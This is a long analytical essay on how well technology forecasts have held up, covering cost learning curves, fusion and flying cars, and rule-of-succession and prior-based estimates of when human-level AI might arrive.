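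A programmer who graded a different group of futurists that year thought Karnofsky was far too generous. He argued that near misses should count as misses, and that some of the passages Arb marked as right made no prediction. One was only a question about whether computers would make professional sports less interesting.

They also disagreed about Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for his timetable for the singularity. Karnofsky cited a project in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, and reported that false ones outnumbered true ones almost three to one. The critic pointed out that this counted individual ratings, although volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of 105 came out as "true". He also graded a list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as evidence of 86 percent accuracy, and counted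 4 of 59 predictions as correct, or 7 percent.

The critic is right about the counting, and the gap between 86 and 7 percent shows that a futurist's score means little unless you know the grading rules. Some forecasters still do better than others under strict grading. Asimov and Clarke were right more than a third of the time, even with every ambiguous case counted against them. The critic also thought that people with deep technical knowledge forecast better, but he chose his examples from memory and partly for having been right, so they can't establish that.

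Graders can also be too harsh. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this prediction as wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's post disputed the grade. The first satellite flew in 1957, and astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969.

In the newer *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked a language model to find and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions it found matched ones that Arb had found, and seven of those received the same grade. Where the grades differed, the model's grade was generally harsher. Across runs, the model found between 12 and 17 predictions in the same article, so even the number of predictions depends on interpretation.

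Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts because so many are vague or difficult to check. That is a good reason to doubt any exact percentage of forecasts that came true, but the studies still rule out the view that technology forecasts almost never do.

### Is AI in the better group?

Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than most. In Albright's study, about 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87 percent for sensors, networks and other information technologies, and 65 percent for weapons, vehicles and protection. The difference was statistically significant even when they counted half-right forecasts as failures. Fye and colleagues also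 found that forecasts about computers and robots were unusually accurate, but they could not explain why from their data.

Wang saw a similar split in Popular Mechanics. He wrote that most of the magazine's predictions from 1903 to 1950 came true, while most of those from 1950 to 1970 did not, except in communications. He wondered whether the failures had a common cause, since many of the predicted technologies needed the very cheap energy that people in the 1950s expected from nuclear power. J. Storrs Hall gives a similar explanation for the absence of flying cars.

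Wang's evidence is weaker than the scored lists. It comes from a picture book, *The Wonderful Future that Never Was*, whose compiler had every reason to pick colorful failures, and Wang warns that it is not systematic. The older predictions had also had more time to come true. A 1965 prediction, one of the later ones, described self-driving cars on automated highways. Driverless taxis have since begun carrying passengers, but they don't use the control cables that General Motors wanted to put under the road.

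If Wang is right about energy, there are fewer independent failures than there appear to be. A dozen predictions that all assumed cheap nuclear power are closer to one wrong prediction than to twelve. The successes overlap too, because cheaper and faster chips made most of the computing predictions come true together. The gap between fields is probably real, but it may reflect two big trends, one in energy and one in chips, rather than a general law about information and matter.

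The line between information and physical technologies is also blurry. Kott and Perconti put an unmanned sensor that recognizes targets in the information group, but automated target recognition for weapons in the physical group. Driverless cars could go in either. Anyone who sorts technologies after seeing which ones arrived can make the pattern look clearer than it was.

Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, because Albright reported the gap in 2002 and Kott and Perconti found it again in forecasts about a different subject. Albright also suggested a cause that was visible at the time. Computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend an existing trend.

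AI runs on computer chips, which is a good reason to expect useful AI to spread more easily than a technology that needs enormous amounts of energy or a new kind of vehicle. People can also underestimate AI. *Futuristic Physicists?*, an informal survey from the early 2010s, found that the typical physics professor expected robots that could converse intelligently and do housework within 500 years, but not within 50. Intelligent conversation arrived in about ten years, but robots that do housework have not.

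Early forecasts of human-level AI failed even though AI is a kind of computing. A forecaster in 1967 who went by field alone would have given human-level AI the same 80 percent chance of arriving by 2000 as other computer technologies, and would have been badly wrong. Specialists also waited decades for speech recognition, another information technology. Albright's explanation fits these failures better than the label "information technology" does. In 1967 computers were clearly getting cheaper, but no comparable trend showed how soon they would be able to think.

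## What separated the technologies that arrived from those that kept receding?

Forecasts about computers came true more often than forecasts about vehicles or power plants, but "information technology" is only a label. An explanation should name something that a forecaster could have checked in advance. The histories of fusion, flying cars and the four late arrivals suggest six features that might help a technology arrive:

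1. Versions that fall short of the goal are already worth paying for.
2. Engineers can build a version, test it and start on the next one quickly.
3. Each unit gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of them.
4. Funding grows as the technology improves.
5. The quantity that researchers measure tracks the final goal.
6. Laws, infrastructure and cheaper rivals leave room for the product.

Falling cost has by far the best evidence, because researchers have collected prices and production figures for dozens of products. The evidence for the other features comes mostly from case histories.

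### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an airplane falls in a regular way as its makers gain experience. In modern notation, Wright's law is

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

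At a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32. Cumulative output doubles ten times between the first unit and the 1,024th, so the 1,024th costs 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of what the first one did. At a learning rate of 5 percent, it would cost 60 percent.

Small products have an advantage over large ones even if each doubling of total production cuts their costs by the same percentage, because they can go through more doublings. At a 20 percent learning rate, twenty doublings, to about a million units, would cut the cost to roughly 1 percent of the original. Factories have made far more than a million solar panels, but nobody will ever build a million large power plants.

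Wright's law describes a pattern and doesn't prove that production causes the savings. The main alternative is a generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year however much anyone makes. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most successful products also grows by a fairly steady percentage each year. If a product's cost falls 10 percent a year while its cumulative production grows 30 percent a year, its costs fit Moore's law, and they fit Wright's law equally well with a learning rate of 24 percent. The difference matters to governments because subsidizing early sales speeds up the savings only if production causes them.

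### How far ahead can anyone trust a cost trend?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 products, including transistors, industrial chemicals and beer. For each past year, they fitted the formulas only to earlier data, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

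The typical forecast error grew from around 10 percent after one year to a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Accuracy depended much more on the product than on the formula. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was also only slightly more accurate, and when one law forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too.

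Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the errors grow. They treated each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock, and assumed that later years do not cancel the shocks. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from the shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from a small error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew as the formula predicts. The model also matched the size of the errors, but only when part of each year's shock carried over into the next year.

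The price of solar panels tended to fall by about 10 percent a year, and in a typical year it departed from that trend by about 15 percent. Under Farmer and Lafond's full formula, the most likely price after ten years is therefore 37 percent of the starting price, with a two-in-three chance that it is between 18 and 76 percent. That range is wide, but all of it is below the starting price. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at only about 5 percent.

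Solar panel prices have so far fallen faster than that forecast predicted. Extending the trend from 82 cents a watt in 2013 gives 27 cents for 2024, in 2013 money. Large buyers were paying Chinese factories about 7 cents. Under the formula, a price that low had roughly a one in twenty chance. The comparison is a little unfair, since large buyers pay less than the average customer, but other forecasts erred in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and trend models predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

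These results apply only to products whose costs were already falling. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of both cost and production data. No fusion plant has ever had a price, and the Aerocar, Moulton Taylor's flying car, certified in 1956, was never produced in large enough numbers. Cost trends can therefore help predict how a product will improve once people are buying it, but they are little help in predicting whether people will ever buy it.

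### Why small, standard products improve faster

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt compared 12 low-carbon technologies in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020) to explain why some get cheaper much faster than others. They proposed that it depends on how complex the design is and how much each buyer needs it customized. A solar panel is simple and much the same everywhere, while a nuclear plant is complex and its builders have to adapt it to the site and to local rules.

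Complexity slows learning because engineers find it very hard to simulate a complex machine or test it in a laboratory, according to a summary from IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university. *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, a Climateer blog post about an interview both researchers gave to the podcast Volts, gives two more reasons. A solar panel has so few components that improving one improves much of the product, while improving one of a nuclear plant's many components makes little difference. The parts of a reactor also affect one another, so an engineer who changes one has to check the rest. Learning can also slow when a product is very simple, as with lumber, which no longer gets much cheaper because sawmills have little left to improve.

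Malhotra and Schmidt's categories depend partly on judgment, and they asked other researchers to develop replicable measures of complexity and customization. Size is easier to measure. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020), Wilson, Grubler and colleagues compared energy technologies ranging from tiny devices to power plants of about 1,000 megawatts. They found that smaller technologies had higher learning rates, and that size accounted for about a third of the variation in those rates.

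That result could have been misleading, because the usual learning rate for energy technologies counts capacity. A company that builds one large plant adds as much capacity as one that builds two plants half the size, but it gets less practice. Wilson and colleagues therefore recalculated the rates by counting units and removing the savings from making each unit bigger. Size still accounted for about a third of the variation.

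Researchers also found that technologies with a lower price per unit had fewer parts and spread faster. In data on 350 electricity projects, the risk of going over budget rose with size for nuclear, hydroelectric and fuel-burning plants, but fell with size for solar and wind farms. A large solar farm consists mostly of copies of a product that the builders already know how to install.

A large unit can still get cheaper by getting larger. Wilson and colleagues cite research attributing almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970 to bigger plants. Bigger factories, rather than practice, account for over a third of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 2001 and 2012. For some purposes, no small version exists. Wilson and colleagues give long-haul flights as an example, and magnetic fusion may be another, because heat escapes more slowly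 from a larger plasma.

Size did not hold back flying cars. Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), and an Aerocar was not much bigger. But Taylor built only six or seven, while Ford's market study found demand for 25,000. If each doubling of cumulative production had cut the cost by even 10 percent, going from six Aerocars to 25,000 would have cut it by about 70 percent, to less than the price of the cheapest light plane. Nobody knows the real rate, because no manufacturer was willing to pay for the first few thousand.

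### What would fusion's learning rate be?

Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so any learning rate for fusion is a guess. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) infers the rates fusion researchers have been assuming from 56 cost studies published between 1975 and 2024. For magnetic fusion, the average estimated construction cost, in 2018 dollars, is about $12,600 per kilowatt of capacity for the first plant and $6,100 for the tenth. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.3 doublings, so that drop implies a learning rate of almost 20 percent per doubling.

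Fission plants have had much lower learning rates. Böhnlein and colleagues cite historical rates of 2 to 15 percent, depending on the country and design, and in some cases costs rose. At rates of 2 to 15 percent, the tenth fusion plant would cost between $7,300 and $11,800 per kilowatt.

The rate of almost 20 percent may be somewhat too high even as a summary of what fusion researchers assume. The most expensive "first plants" in the data are ITER, the international experiment in France, and a planned Chinese test reactor, neither of which is a commercial power plant. Including them makes the drop in cost from the first plant to the tenth look steeper. The 30 percent rate for laser fusion has even less support, because none of the studies estimated the cost of a first laser plant. Böhnlein and colleagues instead took the cost of a first magnetic fusion plant and added about 30 percent.

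A second group surveyed experts and reached a similar conclusion. Its lead researcher, Lingxi Tang of ETH Zurich, said earlier assumptions were far from a sensible range, according to the engineering institution IET. Both groups expect fusion's costs to fall more slowly than its developers hope.

Fusion developers hope to lower costs by building many identical plants. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Scaling from research to reality* describes a plan to mass-manufacture plants and connect thousands to the grid by 2050, and cites solar, wind, fission and coal as precedents for growing that fast. Standard designs would reduce customization, but the machine would still be complex. Building two thousand plants would mean doubling the total number built about 11 times. If each doubling cut the cost per plant by 20 percent, the cost would fall to 9 percent of the first plant's, but if each cut it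 by only 5 percent, it would fall to 57 percent. The company would first have to sell the early, expensive plants.

### Customers, test cycles and the right measure

Solar panels had buyers even when they were very expensive. Farmer and Lafond put the cost of a watt of solar capacity in 1956 at $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, some 2,300 times the 2013 cost. Satellite builders paid prices of that order. Fusion power has no such customers, because a plant that produces half the electricity it consumes is useless to a grid. But mRNA vaccines had no paying patients before 2020 either, and they still arrived because investors and then governments funded them.

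Some fusion experiments can be repeated faster than the field's schedules suggest. The company TAE (2026) runs about 50 experiments a day on its current machine and has done more than 100,000 in all. At the National Ignition Facility, the giant laser in California, the staff are lucky to fire two shots a day, writes the physicist John Holdren in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). He estimates that a laser power plant would need about ten shots a second, with fuel pellets costing a few cents each instead of around $10,000.

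The slow step in fusion is building a different machine, and thousands of experimental runs on an existing one are no substitute. Scientists and engineers worked on the Joint European Torus (JET) in England for 40 years (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, 2026). In 2026 ITER described fusion data as scarce and expensive to generate, and noted that computer models have to predict how machines will work in conditions that none has reached before.

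Fusion researchers had an excellent measure of progress, but it was far removed from the final goal. JET's best-known result from late 2023 was an average of 11.6 megawatts of fusion power from 35 megawatts of heating, or 33 percent of breakeven. Holdren points out that the whole machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, and that a power plant could have turned the fusion output into only about 7. By that measure, JET was short of breakeven by a factor of about 70. The 33 percent is a fair measure of the physics but a poor guide to how close engineers are to a power plant.

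The gap also shows up in forecasts. Researchers became more pessimistic about fusion in the years after JET set its record for energy gain in 1997. In the curves that Takeda and colleagues fitted to researchers' statements, the expected wait for a commercial plant peaked in 2001 at 53 years, and the wait for a demonstration plant peaked in 2006 at 29 years.

MIT economist Andrew Lo and his coauthors proposed an "economic Q", the ratio of the money a fusion plant earns to the money its owners spend. It has to exceed 1 whatever the plant's design, according to MIT Sloan. The framework has ten parameters, Physics World reports, and some are costs that nobody can know until someone builds a plant. The price of a solar panel was a much better guide to progress, because the goal was a low price.

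There is less evidence that funding has to grow with progress. The Environmental Defense Fund reports research suggesting that continued spending on research and development can lower costs long after a technology goes on sale. That supports steady funding, but it doesn't show that successful technologies usually get more money as they improve. American fusion budgets rose and fell with the oil price, and mRNA vaccines received large sums because of a pandemic.

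How quickly a technology spreads can depend more on the conditions around it than on the product itself. Among the technologies that Wilson and colleagues studied, cars were relatively small and cheap but took unusually long to spread, because they needed new roads and towns organized differently. Flying cars would have needed at least as many changes, including a new air traffic control system.

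### Scoring the six technologies

The scores in the table describe the years before they arrived for technologies that did arrive, and most of their history so far for fusion and flying cars.

| Feature | Fusion | Flying cars | Speech recognition | Driverless taxis | Solar panels | mRNA vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial versions worth paying for | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
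| Short build-and-test cycles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cost falls with volume | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Funding grows with progress | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Measured quantity tracks the goal | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Room in law, infrastructure and the market | Unknown | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

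Several of these scores are debatable. Speech recognition gets "partly" for falling cost because its developers benefited from cheaper computer chips, which other industries had paid for. Laboratory tests of mRNA take weeks, but clinical trials normally take years. Flying cars get "partly" for partial versions because people bought small planes and helicopters. They get "no" for measurement because a successful flight didn't measure how many people would buy a flying car.

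No feature cleanly separates the four technologies that arrived from the two that didn't. Short test cycles come closest, since only fusion lacked them, but flying cars had them too: Taylor flew his within a few years of drawing it. Solar panels do well on every feature, which is a reason to be wary of how often writers treat them as the model of a successful technology. mRNA vaccines arrived despite having no early customers and little money until the end.

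### Problems with the table

Anyone who picks features after seeing the outcomes can make almost any set of cases look orderly. If a coin toss assigned "yes" or "no" to each of these six technologies, the chance of getting "yes" for all four arrivals and "no" for the other two would be 1 in 64. Someone who tried about 45 such meaningless features would have an even chance of finding at least one that sorted the technologies perfectly. The features here have reasons behind them, but six cases are far too few to test six features.

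Knowing the outcome also affects the scores. In 1980 a careful judge would have said that coal left no room for solar panels on the grid. Before the pandemic, a careful judge might have said that existing vaccines left little room for mRNA vaccines. The scores improved when governments subsidized solar power and when a new virus appeared, so a forecaster would have had to predict those events too.

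Fusion would have scored much better at the start of the 1980s. Its triple product, the standard measure of fusion performance, was doubling faster than the number of transistors on a chip, its budgets had surged in the 1970s, and physicists were still building new tokamaks every few years. Its score fell later, as the machines grew and governments lost interest. So a technology can lose a feature it has today, especially if each advance needs a bigger machine than the last.

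Fission is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that technologies succeed by getting cheaper. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, only 23 years after Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine". Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States then generally doubled or tripled as utilities built more plants, and that experts' cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Part of the increase probably paid for safety, so the costs of earlier and later plants are not fully comparable.

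Nuclear power and the equipment that removes sulfur from power station smoke both spread even though they became more expensive with experience. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to strong support from governments and other institutions. A technology can therefore arrive and supply millions of homes without becoming cheaper, but if its costs rise, it depends on whoever is willing to pay them.

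### Which features survive

Even without the table, there is reason to expect short build-and-test cycles to help. Engineers who can try a new design every month get 120 chances to correct their mistakes in a decade, while engineers who need ten years per design get one. Malhotra and Schmidt reached a similar conclusion from other technologies. Short cycles matter most before anyone has a working prototype, when nobody knows which problems remain. They don't guarantee success. Fission also shows that a large, complex machine can work early if the physics leaves enough room for error.

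Falling cost also helps explain which technologies arrived, but it matters mainly after the prototype works. The pattern holds across dozens of products, and forecasters can partly predict falling costs from a product's size and complexity before it has a long price history. Falling costs make wide use much more likely, but governments can sometimes bring a technology into wide use without them, as with fission.

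A technology also can't come into wide use unless the law allows it, infrastructure supports it and the market has room for it. This requirement explains the delay of flying cars better than the other features do. But these conditions can change suddenly, so they are a poor basis for a long-range forecast.

Early customers help but are not essential. They paid for solar power's first decades, while mRNA and fission had other funders. Growing funding should not be listed as a separate feature, because it so often results from progress, or from events that have little to do with progress, such as an oil crisis or a pandemic. A shortage of money can still delay a technology by decades, as it probably did with fusion.

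A measure that tracks the goal keeps forecasters from extrapolating the wrong trend, but it doesn't make a technology arrive. Fusion's triple product was a good measure of progress toward a hot, dense, well-insulated plasma, but forecasters mistakenly treated it as a measure of progress toward a power plant.

Fusion and flying cars therefore support different kinds of pessimism. A skeptic who cites fusion as a precedent for human-level AI should show that developers will have to wait many years to learn whether each new design works. A skeptic who cites flying cars should show that customers will have a cheaper alternative that serves them nearly as well.

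## How much should decades of missed dates count against a technology?

Most skeptics who cite fusion rely on the record alone and do not compare test cycles or customers. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and by most definitions they still have not done it. Arithmetic can help determine how much that record should lower anyone's estimate.

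### Twenty years away, every year

Fusion power is said to be always 25 years away. A reader of the forum LessWrong once pointed out that the same is true of the decay of an atom of promethium-145, which is radioactive. An atom made a century ago is no more likely to decay this year than one made yesterday, and on average either will last about another 25 years. A physicist could therefore correctly give the same forecast every year until the atom decays.

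A technology could behave the same way if it depended on a breakthrough that was equally likely to come in any year. Suppose its hazard rate, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, is constant at k. The chance that people are still waiting after t years is then

e^(−kt)

If a technology has a constant rate of arrival, k, the median wait for it is ln 2 / k, the time within which it has an even chance of arriving. A median of 20 years means a k of about 3.5 percent a year. The time already spent waiting makes no difference, so if the median wait was 20 years in 1956 and the technology still hasn't arrived in 2026, the median wait is still 20 years. The forecast date slips by one year per year, as in the joke, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

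Another reader objected that physicists don't announce when an atom will decay, miss the date and announce a new one. That objection is fair against anyone who promised fusion by a certain year. But "20 years" can also mean an even chance of arrival within 20 years, and a forecaster who means that should expect the technology to take longer half the time.

Published dates often leave out how uncertain the forecaster was. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he sees only a 27 percent chance of it by then, and his range runs past 2050. If 2028 passes without such AI, many people will say he was wrong, even though he thought it would probably take longer.

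Even a careful forecaster can't repeat "20 years" forever. If a technology has a 3.5 percent chance of arriving each year, which gives about even odds within 20 years, the chance of going 70 years without it is 2^(−70/20), or about 9 percent. Such a wait could be bad luck, but a lower yearly chance would explain it better.

Suppose someone in 1956 thought the median wait was equally likely to be 20 years or 100 years. The chance of waiting at least 70 years is about 9 percent if the median is 20 years and 62 percent if it is 100. After 70 years of failure, this person should favor the slower rate by seven to one. Their estimate of the chance of success within the next 20 years falls from 31 percent to 18 percent, which is still substantial.

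### If the wait so far is all you know

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what happens if we consider every possible rate instead of just two. Suppose that each year has the same unknown probability p of success, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). For n + m failures in a row, it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that n years of failure will continue for m more:

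(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The chance of success within those m years is the remainder, m / (n + m + 1). For AI, with n = 70 and m = 20, this is 20/91, or 22 percent. The chance reaches one half when m is 71, so the median wait after 70 years of failure is about 70 more years.

The answer depends slightly on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Counting in decades gives a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while counting in years gives 48 percent. They solve this by using ever smaller units, which turns the formula into m / (n + m), where n is the time already passed without the event and m is the period being forecast. The choice hardly matters for a record as long as AI's, where counting in decades gives 20 percent and the new formula gives 22.

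Under Laplace's rule, each year of failure adds a year to the median wait, so the forecast date moves two years later for each year that passes. This slip rate of 2 is twice the rate in the fusion joke, even though the forecaster is reasoning correctly from very little information.

In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022) remembers that when the research programs were 10 years old, the reactor was said to be 10 years away. After 20 years it was said to be 20 years away, and after 30 years, 30. If he is right, experts with detailed knowledge of plasmas and budgets did no better than someone who knew only how old the field was.

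Only some of the written record fits this pattern. The American plan of 1976 put a demonstration reactor 22 years away under its reference budget, when fusion research was about 25 years old. But in 2022, when the research was about 70 years old, the curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to published statements put a demonstration reactor about 18 years away.

Turchi also says that people used to make the same "30 years away" joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He thinks it helped that engineers could build and test new versions quickly, which the size and cost of fusion experiments may prevent. He has a stake in this explanation because he works for a company developing compact fusion, but the comparison of fusion with technologies that arrived also supported the importance of short test cycles.

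### The Lindy effect

Laplace's rule is one source of the Lindy effect, the pattern in which the expected remaining wait grows in proportion to the wait so far. People usually apply it to things that last, such as books. A book in print for 40 years will probably stay in print longer than one published last year. Here the effect applies to the continued absence of a technology.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the longer something has lasted, the longer we can expect it to last, simply because we don't know its hazard rate. It doesn't have to become sturdier with age, which is the common explanation. Similarly, if a technology's chance of arriving each year is constant but unknown, each year without an arrival makes the higher rates less likely, so our estimate falls while the true rate stays the same. A lengthening forecast therefore doesn't show that the problem is getting harder.

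This reasoning assumes that past work doesn't make success more likely. Ord also considers cases where the yearly chance of success rises over time. Suppose it starts at zero and grows in proportion to the time researchers have spent, though nobody knows how steeply. After 70 years without success, the median wait is then 29 years instead of 70, and the chance of arrival within 20 years is 40 percent instead of 22. If the yearly chance rises exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears. Human lifespans follow this pattern, so a 90-year-old can expect fewer remaining years than a 60-year-old.

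The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar rule by assuming that we observe a wait at a random moment. This gives a 95 percent chance that the remaining wait is between 1/39 and 39 times the wait so far. For human-level AI, that range is about two to 2,700 years. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott offers the rule as universal, regardless of what else people know about the case. Ord's analysis supports the objection. If you guessed that everyone would live as long again as they already have, you would guess too high as often as too low, but you would predict two more years for a two-year-old and 80 more years for an 80-year-old.

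### Starting from a more sensible guess

Laplace's rule gives absurd answers when a research effort is just beginning. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance in the first ten, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly.

Davidson (2021) tried to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

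Davidson replaced Laplace's 50 percent with a much lower "first-trial probability", 1/N. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance within m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose a better N, Davidson looked at four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's reasoning |
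|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | About ten were in progress, and he expected fewer than one every 20 years |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | History has perhaps two examples |
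| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | The rate at which mathematicians had resolved them |

He considered the ambitious technologies most relevant and the conjectures least, and called all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance of success in the first century. After 64 years without success, from 1956 to 2020, this gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule.

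Under the same formula, the failures should count less for people who expected a long wait from the start. Someone who started with a yearly chance of 1/300 should lower it to 1/370 after 70 failures, a drop of less than a fifth. Someone who started at 1/50 should lower it to 1/120, a drop of more than half. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent must have believed from the start that it would probably take centuries. Such a skeptic may have good reasons, but they have to be reasons other than the missed dates.

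AGI may need many separate breakthroughs, so a single yearly chance of success may be too simple a model. Davidson tested this by requiring several independent goals while keeping the chance of success in the first century at about 25 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent with one goal to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. Early failure is expected when a project has many parts, so it is weaker evidence of trouble later. But the result depends on not knowing how many goals remain, and good evidence that several are still far off would justify a lower figure.

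A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial". Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but argues that his results come mainly from his starting numbers and that other models with similar starting numbers give similar answers. This is a convincing defense of the formula, but it means the estimate is only as good as the four weak arguments behind it.

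### Years, researchers or computing power?

In 1960, AI research involved few people and very slow computers. Counting that year as equal to one in the 2020s gives the early failures too much weight, so Davidson repeated the calculation using two other measures in place of calendar years.

| What counts as one trial | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
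| A 1% increase in all the research done so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop one AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research as a whole. If trials are measured by growth in research, AI was therefore going through them about two and a half times as fast as a typical field. This means AI has failed more times, but will also make more attempts in the coming years. When the starting chance of success is as low as 1/300, the extra attempts matter more. Computing power was growing even faster. In Davidson's cautious scenario, the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but AI companies have already spent more than that on a single run.

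Counting in percentages is a big assumption. If research effort doubles every five years, researchers will do 15 times as much work over the next 20 years as in all previous history. If every hour of work is equally likely to produce the breakthrough, the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives a 94 percent chance of success in that time. If we count calendar years instead, the same rule gives 22 percent after 70 years of failure. Davidson found a similar gap when he kept Laplace's starting point of 50 percent. Counting every researcher's year equally raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 percent to 71 percent.

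He preferred percentages because ideas seem to get harder to find. In many fields the number of researchers has grown exponentially while progress has stayed roughly steady, so each advance has needed more work than the last. That is a good reason not to count every hour equally, and it keeps the results for AI from becoming extreme. Defenders of fusion can argue similarly. Private fusion companies raised about half of their money in the past two years, so if we counted only private money as effort, most of the missed dates would count for little.

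The estimate also depends on when we start counting failures. In a later piece, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson gives the example of the Gherkin, a London tower completed in 2003. It could not collapse before it was built, so the years before 2003 are no evidence of how sturdy it is. For AI, he considered starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 percent to 43 percent. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the later start barely changes the estimate, because the earlier failures had so little effect on it.

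The choice of when to start counting matters most for an intelligence explosion. AI systems can't speed up AI research until they can do a good part of it, and before the 2020s they could do very little. The decades before then are evidence about how hard it is to build capable AI, but almost none about what happens once such systems work on improving AI.

Davidson combined the three clocks and added a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate of the chance of AGI was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent for 2036. He left out all evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, and acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. His figures are best read as a starting point, to be adjusted for what AI systems can do now.

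### Reference class tennis

AI can be placed in classes other than Davidson's four. It is a kind of computing, and Albright's judges found that about 80 percent of computing forecasts for 2000 had come true. It also resembles general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which were useful early but took decades to change most workplaces. Both classes are better guides to useful AI than to human-level AI.

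Human-level intelligence is also something nature has already achieved, like flight and fusion. This shows that it is possible, but not when people will manage it. The fusion in stars has not helped anyone predict when a fusion power plant will be built. Davidson tried to estimate a date for human-level AI from biology and found two very different amounts of computation. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, while evolution may have needed 10⁴¹ to produce brains.

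In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued for the outside view and used it to predict a sudden jump in growth rather than a long wait. He counted about four earlier jumps, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth in each new period was much faster than in the last, and the change came with little warning. If the pattern continues, he argued, the economy could double every week or two in the next period. Hanson expected people to insist that this time was different even after learning that outside views work better, partly because detailed arguments let them show off what they know.

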